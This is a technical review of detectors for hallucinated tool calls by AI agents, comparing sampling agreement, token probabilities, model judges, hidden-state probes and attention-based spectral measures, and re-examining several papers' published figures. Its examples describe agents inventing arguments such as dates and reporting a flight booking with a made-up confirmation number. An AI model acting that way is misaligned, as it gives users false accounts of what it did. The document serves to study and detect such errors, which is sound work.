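Samples 1 and 2 have the same signature, because only the order of their arguments differs. Samples 3 and 4 each have a different signature. Agreement is 2/4, and the uncertainty is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A program that compared the raw text would treat all four outputs as different and calculate an agreement of 0.25. In tests by Ye and colleagues, comparing parsed calls instead of raw text raised the AUROC of a related score, semantic entropy, from 0.72 to 0.74 on the mixed tasks.

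With four samples, agreement can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so an operator has few thresholds to choose from. If many correct calls have one sample that differs from the other three, the operator can avoid those false alarms only by also ignoring every error with an agreement of 0.75. More samples give a finer scale but take longer to generate. Ye and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to generate one output per request for all eight models, and three hours to generate ten.

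Repeated sampling takes more computation than scoring a single output, but it did not improve detection. Agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.74 on the mixed tasks, slightly below the 0.76 for the summed log-probabilities of a single output. Bhandari and Lingthep found AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70 for agreement, below both token scores for all three models. The main advantage of agreement is that it works on closed models.

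### Confidently invented arguments

Token probabilities and agreement between samples both measure how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs, but neither compares the output with what the user said. Suppose the model invents the date 26 March and gives it a probability of 0.99. The date adds only 0.01 to the summed score, and four random samples will all contain it 96% of the time, so both detectors would rate it as safe. They are probably most likely to miss defaults that the model has often seen, such as one passenger or today's date.

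This problem is worse for tool calls than for ordinary questions, because the tool list and the required format leave the model few choices. Ye and colleagues measured an average token probability of 0.97 in tool calls and 0.71 in answers to a set of factual questions. Ten samples formed an average of 3.4 distinct groups for tool calls and 6.4 for the questions.

In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B looked up the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* and added the argument `year=1882`, which did not belong in the call. All the samples contained the same mistake and differed only in the style of quotation marks. The token "year" had a somewhat lower probability than its neighbours, which gave a token score some signal of the error, but the choice of quotation mark was also uncertain, even though it was harmless.

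Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 helped a little, improving the AUROC of semantic entropy by up to 0.04, but raising it further mostly undid the gain. A provenance check seems a better remedy because it catches the date no matter how confident the model was.

Uncertainty scores can help detect calls that the model should never have made. When Ye and colleagues supplemented the simple tasks with requests that the available tool could not fulfil, the summed score had an AUROC of 0.81. Uncertainty was apparently high for many of the models' unwarranted calls.

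### Model judges

A judge is a language model that reads the evidence and decides whether a call is grounded. It can handle paraphrases and derived values that a literal search misses. The prompt for the argument checker in *CAST* (2026), a method for training agents, is typical. It includes the domain rules, the tool list, the earlier conversation with its tool results, and the proposed call. It instructs the judge to assume that the tool is the right one and to decide only whether any argument is fabricated or missing.

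The judge's prompt also defines what counts as a hallucination, so a different prompt could reverse the verdict on the same response. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests models on requests for tools they don't have. Its prompt tells the judge to count a direct answer to the user as a hallucination, because the answer should have come from the tool, but not to count an example of how the tool would work if the user had it.

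The simplest judge is the model that made the call. Ye and colleagues showed each model its own call along with ten sampled alternatives, asked whether the call was right, and used the probability the model gave to "true" as the score. The AUROC on the mixed tasks was 0.68, lower than for the summed token probabilities. A model that gives an invented date a high probability when writing the call may well accept that date when checking it.

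Developers can also fine-tune a judge on calls labelled correct or incorrect, so that it outputs a score instead of a written verdict. These models are called reward models because developers also use them to train agents. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a study of how judges verify arguments, cites ToolRM, which scores outcomes, and ToolPRMBench, a benchmark for models that score each step. A small fine-tuned judge should be cheaper to run than a frontier model, but it needs labelled data and may do worse on tools absent from that data.

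Recent judges have produced very different results. Shan and colleagues gave three of them the coding calls described above, with a condensed summary of the repository:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 69.4% | 53.5% | 17.7 s |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 64.0% | 54.2% | 14.5 s |
| Kimi K3 | 77.1% | 44.5% | 16.8 s |
| Environment rules | 94.0% | 72.2% | 0.0015 s |

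Flagging every call would have given a precision of 56%. At a base rate of 7.9%, even Kimi K3's precision would fall to about 19%.

The current version of *DREAMS* (2025), a system of agents for simulating materials, reports much better results. Its developers wrote detailed rules for the judge and tested them on 145 realistic tool calls, each of which was valid or had one inserted defect. When the majority of three verdicts was used, Claude Opus 4.8 made 2 false alarms and missed 5 defects, while Claude Fable 5 made 1 false alarm and missed 3. The developers had refined the rules by trying to break them with similar scenarios, so the judges may do worse on unfamiliar errors.

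The difference probably comes more from the task than from the models. A judge given a summary of a repository has to guess whether a particular file exists, while code can check. Judging is much easier with clear rules and the relevant evidence. It therefore makes sense to use code for whatever it can check and reserve the judge for questions of meaning.

This also saves time and money. The judges that Shan and colleagues tested used between 1,900 and 19,200 tokens per call. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that is 0.4 to 4 cents per call, or 8 to 77 cents for a task with 20 calls. If the agent waited for every verdict, the same task would take five to six minutes longer. Waiting for a verdict might be acceptable before a large payment, but not before each of a coding agent's routine commands.

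### Finding the step that went wrong

A judge that reviews a whole run can decide whether it contains an error, or also name the step responsible, which is harder. If an agent invents a flight date, books the flight, then reserves a hotel and a car for the same day, the final itinerary may look wrong, but three calls contain the wrong date and the judge has to trace it back to the first. This is more difficult because the tools accept the date and return normal confirmations.

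The *AgentHallu* benchmark (Liu, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) tested 13 models on both tasks. It contains 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, with an average of 7.6 steps per run. Human annotators found hallucinations in 443 of the runs. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the wrong final result right. Annotators initially agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run contained a hallucination, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible.

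The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. For tool-use errors, such as missing calls and wrong arguments, the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%. GPT-5 scored 4.9%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest at 19.4%. Even deciding whether a run contained an error was difficult. GPT-5 was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 64% for calling every run hallucinated.

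These runs were harder than ordinary ones because Liu and colleagues removed any on which four model judges fully agreed. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better. When GPT-5 was prompted to read the run one step at a time and stop at the first error it found, its accuracy in naming the step rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, above the best score with the standard prompt. Average token use rose from about 7,400 to 25,500 per run, and its score for deciding whether there was an error fell slightly.

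*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) scores the choice of the earliest hallucinated step separately from the verdict on the whole run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) credits a judge only if it beats the best of three rules that always name the first, middle or last step. This is a stricter test than comparison with random guessing, because always naming the first step can score well if a benchmark's errors tend to occur early. The 11.6% average for tool-use errors is only 4.4 points above random guessing, so one of these rules might match it.

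## Classifiers trained on the model's hidden states

Before a model outputs token probabilities, each of its layers computes a hidden state of several thousand numbers for every token. A probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples which hidden states tend to accompany wrong tool calls. In principle, it could catch an invented date even when the model assigned it a high probability, because the hidden states may differ between a date copied from the user and one the model made up. Probes add very little computation, but they require access to the model's internals, and in the published tests they did not consistently beat simpler detectors.

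### How to build one

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each gives every token a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. A layer updates a token's numbers using those of earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the end of a call can carry information about the whole call and the conversation before it. Healy and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Collect requests that come with a correct reference call, hide the reference, and let the model write its own call.
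2. Save the final layer's hidden states at the first token of the function name, at all the argument tokens, and at the closing bracket.
3. Label the call 1 if its function name or arguments differ from the reference after normalisation, and 0 if they match.
4. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the saved numbers.
5. Choose an alarm threshold using calls that were not in the training data.

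Write h_func and h_end for the hidden states at the function name and the closing bracket, and A for the set of argument tokens. The classifier's input is the feature vector

z = [h_func ; (1/|A|) × Σ_{t in A} h_t ; h_end]

The semicolons mean that the three lists are joined end to end, so z has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier is a neural network with one layer of 512 units:

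p = σ(w₂ · ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂)

Training adjusts the weights W₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts the result to a score p between 0 and 1. If p is above the threshold, the software can block the call, ask the user or have the model try again. A linear probe is simpler, with one weight per input number: p = σ(w · z + b).

It is unclear whether the probe that Healy and colleagues tested used all three positions. They give its input size as 4,096 numbers for Llama, which is enough for only one hidden state, and they end up recommending a plain average over all tokens. The choice probably matters little, since they compared ten ways of combining hidden states on shopping calls by Qwen-7B and all ten had an AUROC between 0.716 and 0.721.

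The labels matter more, because the probe learns whatever definition of an error they contain. Healy and colleagues call their training unsupervised because nobody labels calls by hand, but every request still needs a reference call. Their labels count a lucky guess as correct, so training does not teach the probe to tell a guessed value from one copied from the request. The operator of a booking agent would want labels that record whether the user gave each value.

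### Checking the first results

Healy and colleagues compared their probe with two detectors that sample the same call several times and measure agreement. For GPT-OSS-20B, their comparison table lists a recall of 0.86 for the probe and 0.79 for both sampling detectors. According to its caption, the table covers only the hallucinated calls, but the probe's figures appear to be weighted averages that also include the correct calls, which are the majority. They match the weighted averages in the paper's more detailed results for all three models. The probe's recall also equals its accuracy in every row, which is always true of weighted recall but would be a strange coincidence for the recall of one class.

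The detailed results also give the probe's figures for hallucinated calls alone, which change the comparison:

| Model | Detector | Precision | Recall | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Probe | 0.86 | 0.53 | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Sampling | 1.00 | 0.79 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe | 0.71 | 0.61 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sampling | 1.00 | 0.73 | 24% |
| Qwen-7B | Probe | 0.34 | 0.62 | 17% |
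| Qwen-7B | Sampling | 0.99 | 0.45 | 11% |

The paper does not state the base rates for sampling, but they can be calculated from its other figures. If a detector raises no false alarms, its only mistakes are missed errors, so 1 − accuracy = b × (1 − R), where b is the base rate and R the recall. For Llama, an accuracy of 0.935 and a recall of 0.733 give b = 0.065 / 0.267, or 24%, whereas 43% of the Llama calls in the probe's results are wrong. The two base rates for Qwen also differ by more than rounding can explain. Healy and colleagues therefore can't have tested both kinds of detector on the same labelled calls for these two models, and only the GPT-OSS comparison seems to be like for like.

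In that comparison, sampling would catch about 464 of the 587 wrong calls with no false alarms, while the probe catches 311 and raises 51 false alarms. The probe has the higher recall only for Qwen, although the paper claims it does for every model. For Qwen, about two thirds of the probe's alarms are false, and its accuracy of 74% is lower than the 83% a detector would get by never raising an alarm. If 5% of calls were wrong, the probe's precision would be about 50% for GPT-OSS, 15% for Llama and 12% for Qwen.

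However, the sampling results look too good. A recall of 0.79 without false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.9, while Ye and colleagues measured 0.74 with ten samples per call. This one study is not enough to conclude that sampling is the better detector, and the probe takes much less computation to run.

Three of the four researchers later tested a stronger version of the probe, which used the same three positions but took hidden states from eight layers instead of one (Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*). On single calls from the Glaive data, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.848 to 0.969 across seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The training and test data had no reference calls in common, although the same tool could appear in both.

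The probe did worse on harder tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard that needed two to four calls at once. Its AUROC there was 0.90 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.80 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B. The test sets were small, and the 95% confidence interval for Llama-3.1-8B runs from 0.54 to 0.83.

### Layers and model size

The broadest test of probes on tool calls is by Yeats and colleagues (August 2026). They ran 18 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 750 Berkeley tasks. The linear probes used the hidden state of the last token in each call, with a separate probe for every fifth layer. The 14 models in the main analysis got 9% to 16% of their calls wrong.

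AUROC tended to peak in the middle to late layers, so the final layer, which Healy and colleagues used, may not be the best choice. Yeats and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent more abstract properties of a call, such as whether it is correct.

The best layer also differs between models. An earlier talk, *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2026), listed the best result for each of 15 models. Among the models with 8 billion parameters, the best layer ranged from the 5th to the 30th. An operator has to search for the best layer, preferably on data separate from the final test, because picking the best of several layers on the test data makes a probe look better than it is.

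Probes on the 70-billion-parameter models had an average AUROC about 0.06 higher than probes on models with about 8 billion parameters. Larger models making fewer mistakes does not seem to explain the difference, because among nine models of about 8 billion parameters, tool-calling accuracy explained only 0.5% of the variation in AUROC.

A model's size doesn't reliably predict how well a probe will work on it, though. In the talk, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on CoALM-8B but 0.84 on the much larger CoALM-70B. Noël and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.89, 0.92 and 0.92 for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, so most of the gain came between 1 and 3 billion.

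The individual figures are also noisy. A model that gets 9% of 750 calls wrong makes only 66 errors, about 20 of which end up in the test set. With so few, an AUROC of 0.85 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1.

### Errors or just difficult tasks?

A probe can score well by recognising the kinds of request that a model often gets wrong, without detecting anything about the particular call. The Berkeley tasks make this easy because accuracy varies by programming language, and the hidden states almost certainly show which language a call uses. Of the 750 tasks, 600 use Python, 100 use Java and 50 use JavaScript. The 14 models got 88% to 98% of the Python tasks right, but only 53% to 65% of the Java tasks and 42% to 76% of the JavaScript ones.

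A rule that flags every Java and JavaScript call and no others would catch 54 of Llama-3.3-70B's 79 errors and flag 96 of its 671 correct calls. The AUROC of a yes-or-no detector is (R + 1 − F) / 2, where R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, so this rule would have an AUROC of (0.68 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.77. Across the 14 models, the same calculation gives 0.68 to 0.79. A probe with an AUROC just above 0.80 may therefore add much less than it seems to.

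The probes beat perplexity on average, most clearly in the smaller models, where perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.62. But the language rule would also beat perplexity for those models, with a mean AUROC of about 0.72.

Probes also did well on the Glaive tasks, which all use Python, so the programming language can't explain all of the results. AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.98 for all five models. It was only slightly lower when the probes had to detect only calls with a wrong value of the right type, which a schema check would accept. This is probably the best evidence that probes can find errors that simple rules miss.

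Performance fell sharply when probes were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Yeats and colleagues trained probes on Glaive to detect wrong values and tested them on the Berkeley tasks, then did the reverse. AUROC peaked at 0.70 to 0.75, in layers about halfway through the model. An operator who trains a probe on public data and applies it to a company's own tools should probably expect an AUROC closer to this range than to 0.95.

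The researchers also tested whether a probe can detect types of error absent from its training data, which matters because nobody can anticipate every error. They trained probes on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, and tested them on needless calls, invented names and wrong data types. Then they swapped the two sets of errors and repeated the experiment. For many models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.75 in both directions, and scores were about 0.05 to 0.1 higher for the largest models than for the smaller ones.

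Yeats and colleagues conclude that the probes learn general features of incorrect calls. That may be right, but the programming language could also explain the result. If both groups of errors are more common in Java, a probe that learns to recognise Java from one group will also detect the other. Repeating the experiment on the Python tasks alone would help to settle this.

### The price of high recall

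A probe set to catch nearly all errors also raises many false alarms. At 90% recall, Yeats and colleagues measured false-positive rates of about 34% for the largest models and 50% to 60% for the smaller ones. With an error rate of 5%, precision would then be about 12% for the largest models and 7% to 9% for the smaller ones.

Probes can do better on individual models. The rate at 90% recall was only 15% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the main analysis left out because the model made too many errors, and 50% to 60% for its tool-tuned relative Hermes-3. Yeats and colleagues see this as a sign that probes work less well on models tuned for tool use.

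However, the two models made different errors. Wrong data types accounted for 79% of the Llama model's errors and 31% of Hermes-3's. These errors may be easier for a probe to detect, so a fairer comparison would remove them and train both probes on the rest.

### Comparison with token probabilities

The tests so far mostly used single, well-specified requests. In November 2026, Bhandari and Lingthep compared probes with uncertainty scores on the multi-step tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark. Under ordinary conditions, with 303 to 337 tool-calling steps per model, the AUROCs were:

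| Model | Probe | Token entropy | Mean log-probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Both token scores beat the probe for all three models, and they need no training data. None of these differences was statistically significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers make many comparisons. The results give no reason to prefer the probe, though they don't prove that entropy is better. When the researchers manipulated the agents' instructions or tools, probes trained on ordinary runs were no more dependable, and in one case did worse than guessing.

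The probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an average precision of 0.78 but an AUROC of only 0.62. Random guessing would give an average precision equal to the share of wrong steps, so the two scores suggest that well over half of the steps were wrong.

Several choices put the probe at a disadvantage. It used the final layer's hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written any of the call, so it had to predict an error from the prompt alone, while entropy was computed from the finished call. Bhandari and Lingthep also trained a separate probe for each step of a task where they could. With 96 tasks split into five parts, each of these probes had at most 77 training examples for several thousand input features. Yeats and colleagues had 525 examples per model, and Healy and colleagues had about 1,450.

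More data and a better layer might well have reversed the result. But an operator with a new agent may also have only a few dozen labelled examples, and token entropy is then the safer choice.

Results from factual questions are similar. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models on 500 trivia questions. The probability a model assigned to its own answer was a better detector than a probe for all five models with at least 410 million parameters. Its AUROC was 0.02 to 0.10 higher in the results table, although the abstract gives a maximum difference of 0.157. For the two smallest models, the probe was slightly better, but neither detector worked well.

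Roy and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by shifting the hidden states in the direction the probe had learned, but this corrected none of them in any model. That direction may correlate with errors without causing them, although changing the hidden states in a different way might still work.

### Predicting a skipped call

Unlike token probabilities, a probe can produce a score before the model writes anything, so it is useful for detecting when a model skips a tool it needs and there is no call to score. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes linear probes that use the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a request needs a tool. Their AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96 across six models, and it stayed above 0.9 even where a model could not act on this information in its output.

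An operator could raise an alarm whenever the probe predicts that a tool is necessary and the model answers without one. In the flight booking example, this could stop the model from reporting a booking with a made-up confirmation number. The operator could also catch needless calls by raising an alarm when the model calls a tool that the probe predicts is unnecessary.

Precision could still be low if the model almost always calls a tool when it should, because most alarms for skipped tools would then come from requests the probe misjudged. The operator would therefore have to measure precision on the model's actual answers.

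### Who can use a probe

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, groups detectors by the access they need. Black-box detectors use only the model's text, gray-box detectors also use token probabilities, and white-box detectors use internal signals such as hidden states. A probe is a white-box detector, so a company that uses a closed model through an API cannot build or run one on that model.

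The provider of a closed model can use a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. *CHORD* (2026), which describes another detector based on hidden states, says this about its own method. Google has added such classifiers, called probes, to production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Customers could benefit if a provider returned a probe's score with each call, but they would have to rely on the provider's choice of training data and definition of an error.

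For a company that runs an open model on its own servers, getting the hidden states is mostly an engineering problem. When Yeats and colleagues ran their experiments, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, exposed only the final layer. They therefore generated the calls with vLLM and then passed each finished call through a second copy of the model to collect the other layers. This works for research but adds a step to every call in a live system.

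Newer versions of vLLM can save hidden states from any chosen layers. Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that four layers of an 8,000-token conversation take up 268 megabytes. This is too much to return with the model's response, so vLLM writes the hidden states to a file. A linear probe that uses one token in one layer needs only about 8 kilobytes. By default, the file contains only the hidden states of the prompt, according to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* guide. These are enough for a probe that predicts whether a request needs a tool, but a probe that scores the call itself requires the operator to turn on an extra option.

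A probe is also specific to the model it was trained on, because the same position in two models' hidden states generally represents different things. Healy and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier for each model. An operator who switches models has to collect new hidden states, label the new model's calls and retrain the probe, whereas a schema check or a model judge would need no retraining.

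Access to hidden states does not guarantee better detection. Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, one of which covers tool calls, and found that greater access to the model raised the best achievable performance but did not reliably improve results. An operator who has both token probabilities and hidden states could start with token entropy and add a probe only if it catches more errors at the same false-positive rate on calls from their own system.

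## Detectors that read attention patterns, and why studies rank detectors differently

The pass that produces a model's hidden states also produces attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every earlier one. Spectral detectors treat these weights as a graph and measure its structure. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues trained hallucination probes on such measurements in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025), and Noël applied the idea to tool calls. The signal seems real, but Noël's most striking results come largely from flagging nearly every call or from a very high base rate. Later comparisons rank spectral detectors, probes and simpler scores differently, mostly because they tested different things.

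### From attention weights to a graph

Take four tokens from the flight booking: "to", "Sydney", "date" and "26". In one layer, the attention weights might be:

| Token | to | Sydney | date | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| date | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 26 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Each row shows where one token's attention goes, and adds up to 1. The zeros are there because a token cannot attend to later tokens.

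Noël turns the table of attention weights, A, into a graph by averaging the two directions, so the link between tokens i and j has strength W_ij = (A_ij + A_ji) / 2. A real layer has many attention heads, each with its own table, and Noël averages over these too. In the example, the links to–Sydney and date–26 have strength 0.3, to–date and Sydney–26 have 0.1, and the other two have 0.05.

The graph's Laplacian is L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of W. Here it is:

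```
 0.45  −0.30  −0.10  −0.05
−0.30   0.45  −0.05  −0.10
−0.10  −0.05   0.45  −0.30
−0.05  −0.10  −0.30   0.45
```

The Laplacian is useful because it measures how much a quantity varies between linked tokens. If each token i has a number x_i, then

xᵀLx = Σ_{i<j} W_ij (x_i − x_j)²

This is small when strongly linked tokens have similar numbers. Each eigenvector of L is a pattern of numbers over the tokens, and its eigenvalue λ is larger when the pattern varies more across strong links. The example has eigenvalues of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The pattern for 0 gives every token the same number. The pattern for 0.3 separates "to" and "Sydney" from "date" and "26", and the patterns for 0.7 and 0.8 change sign within those pairs.

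Write N for the number of tokens, λ_1 to λ_N for the eigenvalues in rising order, E_m for the squared size of the hidden states' component along pattern m, and p_m for E_m divided by the sum of all E. Noël's four measures are:

- Fiedler value = λ_2. This shows how well connected the graph is. It would be 0 if "date" and "26" had no links to the other two tokens.
- Spectral entropy = −Σ p_m log p_m. This is high when the hidden states spread evenly over many patterns.
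- Smoothness = 1 − (Σ λ_m E_m) / (λ_N Σ E_m). This is near 1 when strongly linked tokens have similar hidden states.
- High-frequency energy = Σ_{m>N/2} p_m. This is the share that falls on the half of the patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

Suppose that each token's hidden state is a single number instead of thousands. With the graph above, two sets of hidden states would give:

| Measure | Hidden states 2, 2, 1, 1 | Hidden states 3, 0, 0, 1 |
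|---|---|---|
| Fiedler value | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.33 | 1.19 |
| Smoothness | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| High-frequency energy | 0 | 0.50 |

Noël hypothesizes that wrong calls look more like the right-hand column and that their graphs are also less well connected. The Fiedler value depends only on attention, while the other three measures also use the hidden states.

Measures with the same name differ between papers. In a later study, Noël and colleagues calculate all of their measures from the attention weights, without the hidden states. They calculate entropy from the eigenvalues themselves, which gives 1.03 for both columns. Their smoothness index rises when the attention signal varies more across the graph, whereas a high value in Noël's earlier paper means little variation. Applying a threshold from one paper to the output of the other's code would give meaningless results.

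### What Noël's settings catch

Noël tested three open models on 1,000 general calls each, from the Glaive data, and two of them on another 1,000 finance calls. The paper recommends different combinations of measures and layers for different purposes. For Llama 3.1 8B they include the following, with the last two columns calculated from the published figures:

| Purpose | Calls | Features | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | Precision at a 5% base rate |
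|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest recall | General | Smoothness in layer 26 | 98.2% | 23.6% | 88% | 6% |
| High recall | General | Five | 97.7% | 34.0% | 53% | 9% |
| Highest AUROC | General | Five | 78.8% | 48.9% | 23% | 15% |
| No false alarms | General | Five | 10.1% | 100% | 0% | Unknown |
| Balance | Finance | Three | 86.1% | 81.0% | 32% | 12% |

The layer-26 smoothness feature flags about 900 of every 1,000 calls, which is barely better than flagging them all. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.845 for Llama, 0.875 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 0.900 for Mistral 7B, which suggests that Llama's errors were the hardest of the three to separate from correct calls. Noël nevertheless treats the smoothness feature's recall as evidence that Llama's errors are "spectrally catastrophic" and unusually easy to detect.

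The layer-26 feature's AUROC of 0.541 is also too low for smoothness to have collapsed in nearly all wrong calls and stayed high in correct ones. Other layers give a useful signal, though not a near-perfect one. When Noël picked the best layer for each model, smoothness alone had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81 on the general calls, about as good as token probabilities in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

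The finance setting has the best balance of precision and recall in the table, and Noël calls it the best overall configuration for balanced deployment. Yet the attention features worked worse on finance calls, where the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with at least 0.77 on general calls. The high precision comes largely from the base rate of 61.3%.

Noël also compares the 86% recall on finance calls with the recall of about 73% that sampling agreement reached in the study by Healy and colleagues. The comparison is unfair because sampling agreement raised no false alarms in that study, while the finance setting flags a third of the correct calls. The two studies also tested different calls.

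The setting without false alarms caught 22 of 217 errors. Noël suggests rejecting these calls automatically and sending other suspicious ones to a person. This would be sensible if the true precision were 100%, but 22 correct alarms in a row are compatible with a true precision as low as 87% at the 95% confidence level (0.05^(1/22) = 0.87).

Precision could be even lower where errors are rarer. Even with no false alarms among 783 correct calls, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.38%. Akash and Gupta calculated a similar limit for invented tool names: they found none in 2,599 calls and concluded that the true rate could be as high as 0.115%. At a false-positive rate of 0.38% and the same recall, precision would be 58% at a 5% base rate and 21% at a 1% base rate.

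### Choosing a setting after seeing the results

Those limits hold only if Noël fixed the setting before looking at the 1,000 calls, which seems unlikely. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with four measures each, which gives 128 features and about 265 million ways to choose five of them. Even if none of the features carried any signal, some combinations would look good on any given set of calls.

According to the paper, the measure, layer and threshold were chosen using a held-out set, and thresholds were set from 50 to 100 calls. But the results cover all 1,000 calls, including the 217 errors. The calibration calls were therefore either part of the test data or extra calls that the paper does not describe.

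A set of 50 to 100 calls would also contain only about 10 to 20 errors, far too few to identify five features that avoid every false alarm among 783 correct calls. Noël notes that the Fiedler value of layer 1 appears in all of the top five configurations, which suggests that the configurations were ranked by their results. The published recall and precision are therefore probably too high, but measuring by how much would require new calls.

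For the same reason, the method is only partly "training-free". It learns no weights, but it needs labelled calls to choose features and a threshold for each new model. On general calls, Noël's highest AUROC came mainly from smoothness in layers 17 to 23 for Qwen, and from high-frequency energy in layers 24 to 30 for Llama. *Geometry of Reason*, a related paper by Noël on mathematical reasoning, links such differences to the design of the attention mechanism. In models where each token attends only to a window of recent tokens, the strongest signal was smoothness in late layers rather than high-frequency energy.

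Sampling temperature can also change which measure detects hallucinations better. When Noël raised it from 0.3 to 1.5 for Qwen, the best AUROC for smoothness fell from 0.81 to 0.67, while the best for the Fiedler value rose from 0.66 to 0.75.

### The comparison across model sizes

The later study by Noël and colleagues, presented at a workshop of the ICML 2026 conference, is more careful. It used 70% of the calls for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing, and gave every detector the same calls and labels. It compared the hidden-state probe with two detectors based on attention, both of which use attention-only versions of the four measures and a fifth, the sum of the eigenvalues:

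- The layerwise detector trains 200 small decision trees on the value of every measure in every layer.
- The trajectory detector summarises how each measure changes from layer to layer, with 15 statistics such as its mean and slope, and feeds these into a logistic regression.

The AUROCs on the Glaive calls were:

| Model | Probe | Layerwise | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | **0.922** | 0.918 | 0.856 |
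| Gemma 4 2B | **0.967** | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.947 | **0.957** | 0.896 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | **0.948** | 0.933 | 0.905 |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | **0.969** | 0.924 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | **0.888** |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.882 | **0.917** | 0.907 |

Noël and colleagues conclude that the best detector depends on model size. They recommend the layerwise detector for models with up to 3 billion parameters or at least 14 billion, and the trajectory detector at 8 billion. Their table does not support the advice for small models, since the probe performed best on three of the four models of that size.

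The advice for larger models is based on one model at each size. Each model had 750 to 1,000 calls, of which only about 110 to 150 were in the test set. The confidence intervals of the probe and the winning detector overlap for every model. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference when detectors score the same calls, but the paper reports no paired test to check for one.

The ranking is unstable, and it changed in a second experiment in the same paper. Noël and colleagues used about 437 new calls for each of the three Llama models and restricted all detectors to eight layers. The probe now had the highest AUROC at every model size, with 0.89, 0.92 and 0.92. The layerwise detector reached 0.57, 0.67 and 0.84, and the trajectory detector 0.55, 0.61 and 0.72.

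Using fewer layers put the attention-based detectors at a disadvantage, but the probe used eight layers in both experiments. Its AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B still rose from 0.848 in the main experiment to 0.916, which the researchers attribute to the smaller sample. That increase of about 0.07 is larger than the probe's deficit on any of the three models where it lost.

Noël and colleagues attribute the trajectory detector's failure on Phi-4 Mini to grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several attention heads share some of their computations. This explanation is also doubtful, because they state that all three Llama models use the same design, and the detector worked well on those in the main experiment. Some other property of Phi-4 Mini must be at least partly responsible.

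The strongest result for attention comes from Berkeley leaderboard tasks that need several calls at once, where the layerwise detector had an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.68 for the probe. On the same kind of task, the probe scored slightly higher for Llama-3.2-3B (0.898 to 0.894) and higher by a wider margin for Qwen-2.5-3B (0.80 to 0.74). These test sets were even smaller.

### Combining detectors

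Noël and colleagues also combined the two kinds of signal with a weighted average:

combined score = α × spectral score + (1 − α) × probe score

The researchers tried 41 values of α and kept the one that worked best on the tuning data. The combined score's AUROC differed from that of the better single detector for each model by between −0.020 and +0.004. For the five smallest models, the best α was at most 0.10, so the combined score was almost the same as the probe's. The researchers think both signals find largely the same errors.

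They conclude that merging never helps, which is slightly too strong. On the Berkeley tasks, the combination scored 0.838 for Qwen-2.5-3B, compared with 0.800 for the probe and 0.742 for the layerwise detector. The sample was too small to confirm or rule out a real gain.

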